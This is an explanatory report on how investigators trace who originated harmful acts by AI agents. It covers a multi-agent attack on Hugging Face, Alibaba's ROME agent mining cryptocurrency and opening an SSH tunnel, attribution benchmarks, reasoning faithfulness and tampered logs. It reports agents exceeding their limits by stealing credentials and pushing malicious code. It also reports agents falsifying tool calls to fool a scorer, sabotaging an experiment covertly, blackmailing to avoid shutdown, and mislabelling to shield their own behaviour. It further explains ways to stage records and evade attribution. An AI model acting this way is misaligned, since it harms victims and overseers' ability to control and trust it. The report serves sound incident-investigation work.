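To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages, excluding shared files, and had an AI agent search for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93, linked six more to an agent in the dataset or a script written by one, and failed to explain one. With an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, OpenAI had found the source of only 25 percent of some 300 messages about the attack.

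The later result is strong evidence that agents wrote nearly all the messages, but a random sample cannot rule out a single human order among tens of thousands of messages. The investigators' work on particular messages is more useful for finding where the harmful aim began. They found the request for credentials in the transcript of the agent that made it, along with the reasoning that led up to it. Some transcripts have missing activity and falsified tool calls, so a little doubt remains.

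The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them to put the steps in order. They worked from moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours. Errors of seconds or minutes would not change the order of the stages in the table, which are hours apart, but they could change which of two agents seems to have proposed something first.

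Knowing which agent acted first does not show that a later agent got the idea from it. On July 9, an agent created a folder on the board as its personal mailbox. About five hours later, another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. It had decided to introduce a new convention after having trouble with the number of messages at the top level of the board. Later, a different agent opened a third agent's mailbox and explicitly copied the pattern. METR treats the second mailbox as an independent invention and the last as imitation, because it could check what each agent had read.

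The most active coordinator, labeled PHASEONE[big] in the report, was not the source of the attack either. It took over research from PHASEONE10841 and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, 9 had received assignments that traced back to this agent. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from about 17 to 48 percent.

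Those assignments were mostly about making cheating look legitimate to ExploitGym's scorer. PHASEONE[big] gave some orders during the attack on Hugging Face, but other agents, including JAN183411, did most of the coordinating. An investigator who treated everything that followed from PHASEONE[big]'s actions as its idea would therefore name the wrong originator. The investigator has to trace each act to the instruction for that particular act.

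Most agents also seem to have joined the attack without an order. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that only 25 had an assignment or division of labour among their motives. The others may have read about the attack on the board and decided to take part, in which case the idea still didn't start with them. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations. If so, that training could help explain how quickly the attack spread, but not who first proposed it.

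Agents on the board developed procedures that resembled human authority. They asked one another for consent, issued vetoes and told others to hold. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a restricted dataset from the Modal sandbox and asked the board for permission. Another agent, 38148c, vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. On July 13, after a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing messages cryptographically, and 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. A valid signature could show which agent had approved a step, but no agent on the board had authority to approve an attack on another company.

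### What were the agents looking for?

Hugging Face did not state a motive in its disclosure. An investigator with only the victim's logs might reasonably have concluded that the agents wanted solutions to their test, because they downloaded private datasets and looked for records of similar tests. METR found that this was one motive but probably not the main one. The agents mostly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked.

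The agents had already found a way to calculate the flags within hours of starting the board, so many had no need to steal the answers. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained by the wrong route, so they looked for information that would help them deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

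The same 100 agents had the following motives, and most had more than one.

| Motive in the agents' reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
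| Helping other agents | 21 |

When each agent was assigned one main motive, about 60 percent were classified as wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 percent as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They also found the two motives difficult to separate, because a record of another agent's attempt might reveal a solution, the scorer's behaviour or both.

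This is why the victim's records could not settle the question. Hugging Face could log which files the agents took, but OpenAI held the messages and reasoning that came before each download. OpenAI's records also had gaps, and METR relied on timelines from both companies for technical details of events inside Hugging Face's systems. A full reconstruction needs both sets of records, although in this case the originator is the same under either motive, because no person had asked the agents to steal solutions or study the scorer.

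### The alerts from Alibaba's training servers

The two sets of records are easier to join when the developer is also the victim. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes such a case from the training of ROME, a model Alibaba built for agent work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

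The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the model's logs contained the tool calls that had caused it. In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside machine get past a firewall. It had also used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

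The firewall alerts match the agent's tool calls, which is convincing evidence that the agent carried out these acts. The alerts alone would not have been enough, because a human intruder on the same servers could have produced similar traffic.

There is less evidence about where the harmful aim came from. Alibaba built many of its programming tasks from material in more than 20,000 GitHub repositories, and a repository can contain a mining program or a planted instruction. The paper rules out the task prompts as the source, but it does not mention a search of the files and tool results that the agent had read. It also does not identify who controlled the outside address or who would have received the mined currency, either of which might have pointed to an outsider.

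*Let It Flow* attributes the mining and tunnelling to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. In this view, both emerged as side effects of learning to use tools. This is plausible, and the absence of any request for them in the prompts supports it. A complete trace would also show where the first mining command came from and whether the agent had read anything suggesting it.

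### How well can software find the decisive step?

People cannot read thousands of long transcripts quickly, so investigators increasingly rely on AI to find the important step. The closest tests of this ability come from research on why agents fail at ordinary tasks. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

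They call a mistake in a failed run decisive if the run would have succeeded had someone replaced that step with a correct one and adjusted the later steps to match. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the decisive error.

The decisive error may not be the step where a harmful aim first appears. The shop's agent delivered all 120 prices, so its run was a success (Z = 0) and had no decisive error. A reviewer could instead count any unauthorised login as a failure. Replacing line 8 would then prevent the failure, but so would replacing the file search in line 6, because the agent would never have found the password. If the reviewer considered that search a mistake, line 6 would be the decisive error, although the idea of logging in does not appear there. Scores on these benchmarks are therefore only a rough guide to how well software can trace an aim.

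The task is difficult even for people. The three experts spent about 84 hours on their annotations and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of them. AI did much worse, with best accuracies of 53.5 percent in naming the responsible agent and 14.2 percent in naming the exact step. On logs from a more complex, hand-built system, the best step accuracy was under 9 percent.

Later benchmarks differ greatly in the length of their runs and the source of the errors. *ReCast* (2026) explains that researchers built Who&When Pro by planting one error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This makes the correct answer more certain, but real failures may have several causes.

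| Benchmark | Failed runs | Source of errors | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Natural | 22.2 |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Planted | 7.5 |
| *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 | Natural | 156.3 |

Scores have risen since 2025, especially on short runs. In tests reported in *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that checks one step at a time found the exact step in 66 to 72 percent of text runs from Who&When Pro. *DeFA*'s own method, which links each step to its sources and later effects, did better on those runs. In the paper's other main test, the method reached 52.7 percent with its best model. Of these methods, *DeFA*'s is the closest to backward tracing, and its improvement over earlier methods suggests that following the links helps.

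High scores are easier to achieve on short runs. A random guess is right about 13 percent of the time in a run of seven or eight steps, but less than 1 percent of the time in a run of 156. Guessing by position can do better if errors tend to occur at similar points. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures how much a method improves on guessing by position alone. It also notes that many benchmarks assume a single clear cause and provide only part of the record.

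Naming the responsible agent remains easier than finding the step. In one variant tested by *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model directly screened logs from Who&When's hand-built system and named the right agent in 53 percent of cases but the right step in only 19 percent. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many of a small model's guesses on these logs were more than 30 steps from the marked step. An investigator who started reading at one of those guesses might never see the instruction that mattered.

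Human annotators also agree less on harder records. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), they agreed almost perfectly on customer-service-style tasks averaging 29 steps, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On programming tasks averaging 120 steps, kappa was 0.67. Some of the disagreement may have come from the code rather than the length, but the result limits how much confidence a single label from a long run deserves.

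The Hugging Face investigation used AI on a much larger scale than any of these benchmarks, and METR describes the investigation's AI analysts as often unreliable. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. The first AI analyst failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the act on the message board, as if those agents could authorise it.

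## Can written reasoning or a re-run show why the model acted?

Investigators who have found the step where a harmful aim first appears may still not know what led the model to produce it. The chain of thought just before that step may state a reason. Investigators can test that reason by re-running the same model from the recorded situation and changing one thing at a time. *Model Incrimination*, a study of six test environments in which models behave badly, collects possible explanations from the reasoning, then alters the environment to see which ones the results support. Nobody knows the true cause of a model's action, so the study relies on agreement between independent experiments.

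### What reasoning text can add

Tool calls alone are often consistent with either an accident or a plan. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., Anthropic, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. The agent objected to a training experiment, and the project lead overruled it. The agent then placed a file of zeros where the training program would load it instead of the approved data, so the program ran normally but the experiment had no effect. A careless engineer might leave such a file behind after a test. But the agent had written that cancelling the job would alert the team, and that "the key, then, is to intervene subtly," which makes an accident very unlikely.

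Reasoning can also show that the model recognised a limit before crossing it, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses this evidence to separate misalignment, where a system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, from mistakes, where it caused harm without realising. Either can happen without a person asking for it, so the distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. A filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough for a confused model, but a model deliberately evading control would find a way around it.

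A mention of a human order in the model's reasoning is most useful when the operator's messages are missing, because it gives investigators something to look for. It doesn't prove that anyone gave the order. In one of the cases the essay collects, DeepSeek R1 read documentation about what would happen if it scored too well, and often interpreted it as an instruction to score badly. An investigator who had only the reasoning might have searched for the person who gave that instruction, when nobody had.

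A model is more likely to write out a plan for a difficult act than for an easy one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and that the companies' most capable models could not carry out long chains of dependent steps without it. A break-in lasting several days should therefore leave plenty of written reasoning, but typing in a password that has just appeared on the screen may need none. The lack of reasoning in the kitchenware shop's record between finding the password in line 7 and logging in in line 8 is therefore not suspicious in itself.

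### How often do models name what influenced them?

Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. One hint only reordered the options, so he left it out of the main analysis. The other five changed 10,276 answers.

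Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method looked for telltale keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
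| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Much of the disagreement about the professor hint probably arose because the keyword method accepted any mention of the professor, while the judge counted only reasoning that used the professor's opinion to reach the answer. By the judge's count, rates also ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, and model size explained little of the difference. An investigator therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one model applies to another.

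These are quiz questions, and a hint is a much weaker influence than an operator's order. Some of the switches may also have been near-random changes by a model unsure of its answer, which would make the acknowledgment rates look too low. Still, the figures give a rough idea of how much to infer when the reasoning doesn't mention an order. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that someone gave an order, and that the reasoning mentions an influential order 70 percent of the time. If the reasoning mentions none, the probability of an order falls to 23 percent (0.3 ÷ 1.3). At the 35.5 percent rate for the earlier-conversation hint, it falls only to 39 percent.

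The final message to the user is much less informative than the reasoning. Using a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the answers. An operator who kept only an agent's messages would have lost most of this evidence. The reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor through its reasoning.

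### Does the stated reason cause the act?

A model can also give a reason that had little effect on what it did. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario from Anthropic's first agentic misalignment study (2025) in which models blackmailed someone to avoid being shut down. The models' reasoning included lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to state their motive.

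Macar and colleagues took 20 blackmail transcripts from each of four models. At each sentence of the reasoning, they had the model write the rest again 100 times and compared the outcomes with and without that sentence. Models often repeat a deleted idea a few lines later, so the researchers kept deleting it until it no longer reappeared. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed what the model did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes, which is 0 when they are identical, was about 0.001 to 0.003. If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, 0.003 would be roughly a shift in the blackmail rate from 50 to 54 percent. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

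Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation lines were mostly rationalisations. The experiment indicates that these sentences weren't driving the decision, but a tendency toward self-preservation could still affect the choice without the model writing it down, and deleting the sentences would not remove that tendency.

They also studied influences that the reasoning never mentions, using 40 questions on which a hint had changed a model's answers. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it, then added that reasoning one sentence at a time to a prompt without the hint. The model became more likely to give the hinted answer as they added more sentences, usually without a jump at any single sentence. A hidden influence can therefore be spread across many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and an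 investigator may find no single line that reveals it.

### Running the situation again

Suppose investigators want to know whether the shop's demand for complete tables led its agent to use the stolen password. They need the same version of the model, with the same settings and tools, and the text it had received before line 8. They also need a harmless copy of supplier C's site, so that the test doesn't repeat the break-in. They run the model from that point 100 times and count the logins. Then they delete "Do not hand in incomplete tables" from the standing instructions, change nothing else, and run it 100 more times.

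Suppose the agent logs in during 40 of 100 runs with the sentence and 2 of 100 without it (invented numbers). If the sentence made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion experiments. The exact rates are less certain. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is between 31 and 50 percent with the sentence and between 0.6 and 7 percent without it. The sentence raises the login rate by about 38 percentage points, give or take 10.

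Based on the same numbers, about two of every 40 logins with the sentence would have happened without it. The other 38 or so depended on it, so there is roughly a 95 percent chance that the login in the original incident did too. This assumes the sentence never prevents a login that would otherwise have occurred, which is reasonable here.

The sentence made the act 20 times as likely, but that doesn't mean the shop asked for the login. The act remains the model's own initiative, although the shop now has good reason to rewrite the instruction. A re-run measures the effect of an instruction, but the investigator still has to read the instruction to decide what the shop asked for.

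The re-run's starting point affects the answer. Starting just before line 8 tests the decision to use a password the agent has already found. Starting from the employee's request in line 2 tests the whole incident, and the agent may never find the backup file. The late start also has a weakness, based on the transplant experiment, because the agent wrote its earlier reasoning while the deleted sentence was still in its instructions. Some of that sentence's influence may therefore remain in lines 5 and 6. If the late start shows no effect, the investigators should try the early one too.

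If the agent never logs in during 100 re-runs, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3 percent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no logins would be 0.97 to the hundredth power, or about 5 percent, so the result excludes only higher rates with 95 percent confidence. A 1 percent rate would produce no logins in 100 runs about 37 percent of the time, yet it would mean about 100 break-ins a year if the shop's agent did 10,000 such jobs. Excluding rates above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs. Investigators examine an act that has already happened, perhaps once in millions of runs, so 100 re-runs without a login are weak evidence that somebody must have ordered it.

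### How much a change in the situation can matter

Real experiments have produced differences as large as the invented one. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to judge whether it had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant". One sentence in the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used as negative examples in training, to discourage such behaviour in future models. With that sentence, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of 90 calls. When the sentence said instead that "compliant" transcripts would be the negative examples, Opus 4.8 was wrong in 3.3 percent of calls.

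Nobody had asked for false labels in either version. Some of the judges' reasoning included the claim that a truthful label would train away good behaviour, and the re-runs confirm that this consequence affected the result. Together, these are unusually good evidence of a model's motive. With the sentence removed, another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was still wrong in 27.8 percent of calls, compared with 85.6 percent in the original version. In the remaining errors that the researchers inspected, the model usually reinterpreted the refusal as a form of compliance, so the same wrong label could have more than one cause.

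Settings that seem purely technical can also change the results. Lynch and colleagues first measured 50 percent for Opus 4.8 because some calls ran out of space before the model gave its label. A larger space limit raised the figure to 74.4 percent.

In the blackmail scenarios, the pressure came partly from the prompt. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion. The prompt included an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction, which did not call for blackmail, cut the blackmail rate from 86 to 18 percent. Someone who saw only the higher rate would greatly overestimate how prone the model was to blackmail under a plainer prompt.

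Changing one thing at a time can still miss causes. In *Why did my model do that*, researchers asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company. The company's files showed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar, and the model raised the alarm in 65 percent of runs. Replacing the surveillance material with something mundane reduced the rate to zero. Removing only the ethical content reduced it to 35 percent, and removing several suspected motives together reduced it to about 3 percent. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on its own, but lowered the rate from 18 to 13 percent after other motives had been removed.

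The recipient made an even larger difference. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88 percent of runs when writing to the company's board, 29 percent when writing to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. Concern for the people under surveillance can't by itself explain that pattern, since a regulator or reporter would be well placed to act on the disclosure. When the researchers removed suspected motives one at a time, removing ethical concern had the largest effect, yet it wasn't the reason the model cited most often.

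Investigators can also vary the amount of a suspected cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to fix many existing errors before it could save its work. In 13 percent of runs, it bypassed them, against its instructions. The researchers suspected a tendency to avoid effort and predicted that the model would do this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. They also let the model choose a narrow review that could hide the evasion, and it didn't choose one more often after cheating. They treat this as only weak evidence that it wasn't knowingly defying the user, because it may have misunderstood the choice or suspected a test.

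### What the frequencies can support

Lynch and colleagues ran each of their agent scenarios 20 times per model. In the training experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Eleven out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 percent, and zero out of 20 with a rate of up to about 14 percent. Lynch and colleagues therefore warn against ranking models by these numbers. They also searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and adjusted them against particular models, so the rates do not estimate how often agents sabotage real work.

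Another of their scenarios shows how much the outcome can vary. A startup founder has paid himself $35,000 and wants the agent on his laptop to help hide it from investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs. Elsewhere in the same scenario, it refused to send a misleading notice, or warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. The founder directed the cover-up, but the model gave the warning on its own initiative. An investigator can learn from re-runs that both were possible, but only the transcript shows which one occurred.

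The UK AI Security Institute's incident report of August 2026 counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so 8.2 percent of runs were affected. If the runs were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 4.5 and 14 percent. But runs that share a task, tools or a faulty configuration are not fully independent. If all ten affected runs had used one badly configured test, the figure would describe that test and be of little use for estimating the rate in others. The same caution applies to the 90 labelling calls, which drew on only 18 transcripts.

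### Re-runs after a real incident

On July 28, 2026, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating models' propensities after incidents. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* defines a propensity as what a model will try to do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

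The investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause in training, including whether particular runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address it. METR asks that investigators be allowed to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Deeper studies could retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts.

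METR did not get all of this when it investigated the attack. According to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and METR could not query it. One commenter there saw no good reason to keep the model from OpenAI's own researchers permanently. A developer can sensibly lock away a dangerous model and still let investigators run it under guard. A different model is a poor substitute. In the funding-email experiment, DeepSeek v3.2 never raised the alarm in the situation where Kimi K2.5 did so most of the time. Even a later version of the same model may have lost the behaviour through retraining.

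Restoring the environment can be harder than keeping the model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends saving at least the message history and copies of the file system, and suggests that a language model could imitate outside services that have since changed. The imitation may omit a detail that affected the model's action. Investigators studying a single decision can avoid much of this problem by restarting from the recorded text and examining only the next tool call. That would work for the shop's login, but not for the whole Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents reacted to one another's messages.

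Lynch and colleagues wrote a scenario loosely based on the MJ Rathbun case. In the scenario, an operator told a Gemini agent to shut down, and the agent secretly kept copies of its memory files. Because the scenario used different instructions and tested a different act, it was not a re-run of the incident and doesn't help determine who originated the attack on Shambaugh.

A model may also behave differently because it notices the test. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers at Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. Awareness can also make a model behave worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites Gemini models that recognised a test for a certain bad act and performed it on purpose. In the funding-email experiment, by contrast, runs in which the model mentioned a possible test had almost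 the same results as the others.

Estimates of how often models notice they are being tested depend heavily on the test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent for test awareness on a version of Anthropic's scenarios. In Lynch and colleagues' training experiment, the model voiced suspicion of a test in at most 2 of 20 runs. Investigators should compare re-runs with and without these remarks, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations when it assessed the risk from companies' internal agents. A re-run from a genuine transcript deserves more weight, because its instructions and pressures are real.

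Even a perfect re-run shows only what the model tends to do, so a person may still have ordered the act. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the operator's private messages are missing. Before considering the act, an investigator puts the chance that they contained an order at 25 percent and assumes that an order would produce the act 90 percent of the time. If re-runs without an order produce the act 40 percent of the time, the probability that someone gave an order is 0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.3), or about 43 percent. If they produce it 2 percent of the time, the probability is about 94 percent. But if the investigator had started with a 1 percent chance of an order, the same 2 percent re-run rate would raise it to only 31 percent. In a real case, the investigator would learn more from the missing messages or an interview with the operator than from another thousand re-runs.

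## How much can be concluded from missing, altered or staged records?

Investigators may never recover an operator's missing messages, and the records they do have may be misleading. The system may not have recorded a channel through which a person could have sent an order. A person or the agent itself may have changed entries. A person or an agent may also have staged behaviour for whoever would read the record, so that every entry is accurate but the overall impression is wrong.

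Missing records mainly weaken findings that a model acted on its own initiative, because such a finding requires that no person gave an order through any channel. One authentic order is enough to show human direction, even if most of the record is missing. Altered or staged records can make human direction look like autonomous action, or the reverse.

### Orders that left no record

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that requires a person to approve every attachment its agent emails to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log shows no approval, and the log from the server that stores approvals is missing for that hour. Zhao classes the email as undecidable, not as a violation, because the missing log may have contained the approval. The same reasoning applies when the records show no human order for an agent's action. If they would look identical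 with or without an order, reading them more closely can't establish whether someone gave one.

Investigators can conclude more from a missing record if they know why it is missing. Under *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), an untested design for recording what groups of agents do, operators would publish in advance a signed list of the channels they record and those they know they don't. Investigators could then distinguish evidence that nobody had arranged to keep from evidence that has disappeared.

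Without such a list, the software's normal behaviour is the best guide. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps a register of the extra agents it starts, but may delete an entry as soon as the run ends or about an hour after creating it, so a missing entry is unremarkable. OpenClaw also never stores the exact text it assembles for each call to the model. If the software normally keeps chats, a missing one is more suspicious, although people also delete chats for privacy.

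Sardianos and colleagues would also number every entry in a channel, so that a jump from 41 to 43 reveals a deletion. Numbering doesn't help with a channel that nobody recorded, such as an employee's private messaging account.

If an instruction is missing from the operator's log, the company serving the model may still have a copy. That copy is harder to find if the operator spread the work over several companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

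### Altered entries

Many logs are protected against later changes. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow. A digital signature shows who vouched for the entries. But neither can reveal an event that the software never recorded. Whoever controls the whole log may also be able to rewrite the chain from the beginning, unless an outsider has kept an earlier fingerprint.

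In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The signature doesn't show which of these happened, so it is uncertain even whether the agent sent that email.

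Most agent records are written only by the harness, the software that runs the agent. This was true of all sixteen agent frameworks that *Hearsay* (2026) examined. The paper also tested how well AI models and a panel of people could read records from five harnesses on fourteen tasks. Some readers correctly named what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, but even the best reader noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. An investigator can therefore explain a run convincingly without noticing that its record is false.

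*Hearsay* then tested a second record of what passed between the harness and the model, kept by the sandbox around the agent. Zhao reports that this outside log caught all 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a hash chain on the harness's own log caught none. With so few trials, the outside log's true detection rate could still be as low as about 88 percent. The outside log would also be less useful against someone who could change both records.

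### Staged behaviour

A person can make a directed act look autonomous without falsifying anything. Suppose the kitchenware shop's employee had already found the password file on supplier C's site. The employee could ask for C's prices, say nothing about the file and wait for the agent to find it. If the agent logs in on 2 percent of runs, running the job 50 times gives about a 64 percent chance of at least one login. The employee could then keep one transcript that shows a login and delete the other 49.

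The surviving transcript would be genuine and could match the invented record line for line, but the employee would have chosen the harmful method and arranged for the agent to use it. Evidence of this would be outside the transcript, in the employee's browsing history or the developer's log of the other sessions. Comparing the transcript with the developer's copy of the same session would not reveal this, because both would be accurate.

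A simpler method is to tell the agent to present the idea as its own, using a channel whose records the person will later withhold. Human prompting may explain some of the dramatic posts on Moltbook. The GTG-1002 attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks to deceive the model, and this tactic could also mislead an investigator who read only one session.

An agent's act can also look as if someone ordered it. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat interface recorded that a user had confirmed an email to a press address, but the approval server, whose log was complete, had no matching approval. The missing approval proves a breach of the firm's policy, but it doesn't show whether the user wanted to send the email, because the only record of the confirmation came from the agent's own software. A model may write in its reasoning or memory file that its owner asked for something. Sardianos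 and colleagues would keep such statements in the record but never count them as evidence of what caused an act.

They also describe "attribution laundering", a way to defeat re-run tests. Suppose ten agents all know a stolen password and any one of them can carry out the break-in. Removing one agent from a re-run changes almost nothing, so each looks unimportant, even though removing all ten stops the break-in. Investigators should therefore test groups of interchangeable agents as well as single ones.

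The companies and people who hold the records may also have reasons to falsify them. A developer looks better if the customer ordered the act, and a customer looks better if the model acted alone. Agreement between their records is therefore stronger evidence than either record alone. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so only an outside party, such as the victim, could provide records to check against OpenAI's.

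### How incomplete were METR's data?

METR's investigation of that attack is unusual because METR measured many of the faults in its own evidence.

| Evidence | Known limits |
|---|---|
| Agents' messages | OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory; agents also used outside services |
| Transcripts | They contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
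| Times | The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so METR estimated the rest |
| Tool calls | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%, contain some false entries |
| Analysis | AI agents did most of it |

Some of the missing activity disappeared when an agent's computing environment restarted, which also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but that were no longer in its memory. Such restarts are unlikely to have removed exactly the messages that would reveal a human order. The gap in records from outside services is more serious, because a person who wanted to hide an order would have had good reason to use such a service.

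All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests. One transcript shows a test word as the output of a command that should have printed something else. METR found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human investigators as well as the automated scorer. It saw no successful attempt to edit earlier entries but could not rule one out. Its search missed a known case of falsification, so the true share of affected transcripts is probably above 7 percent.

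The false entries were about commands and their results. METR found no evidence that agents had falsified their reasoning. The agents seem to have assumed the scorer would not read it. The false entries therefore cast more doubt on whether an agent ran a particular command than on who first proposed the attack, because the proposals appear in messages and reasoning.

The AI analysts are harder to correct for. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they read about, and they also made plain errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it. Their first search for deception missed the false tool calls entirely. An AI analyst's report of no sign of tampering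 is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

### Combining the evidence

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change their view. In the rule's odds form, they multiply the initial odds of one explanation against another by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. The numbers below are all invented for illustration.

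Suppose investigators have ruled out a prompt injection, so either a person ordered the act or the model did it on its own initiative. Suppose also, as with the invented message log in the Rathbun case, that an order would be missing from the record 10 percent of the time. Finding no order then favours the model's own initiative by 10 to 1 (1 ÷ 0.1), because the record would contain no order if nobody had given one.

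Suppose there is also a 30 percent chance that any order went through a channel nobody recorded. An order would leave no trace in all of those cases and in 10 percent of the rest, so the chance of an order leaving no trace is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37 percent. The ratio falls to 1 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.7 to 1.

These ratios measure the strength of the evidence, not the final odds. The starting odds also matter.

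| Starting odds | Probability of own initiative if every channel was recorded | With a 30% chance of an unrecorded channel |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 91% | 73% |
| 3 to 1 in favour of a human order | 77% | 47% |

Searching the existing records more carefully would help very little. If investigators cut the chance of overlooking a recorded instruction from 10 percent to 1 percent, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 2.7 to about 3.3, because an instruction could still have been given through an unrecorded channel. If they instead obtained more records and cut the chance that an instruction went unrecorded from 30 percent to 5 percent, the ratio would rise to about 6.9.

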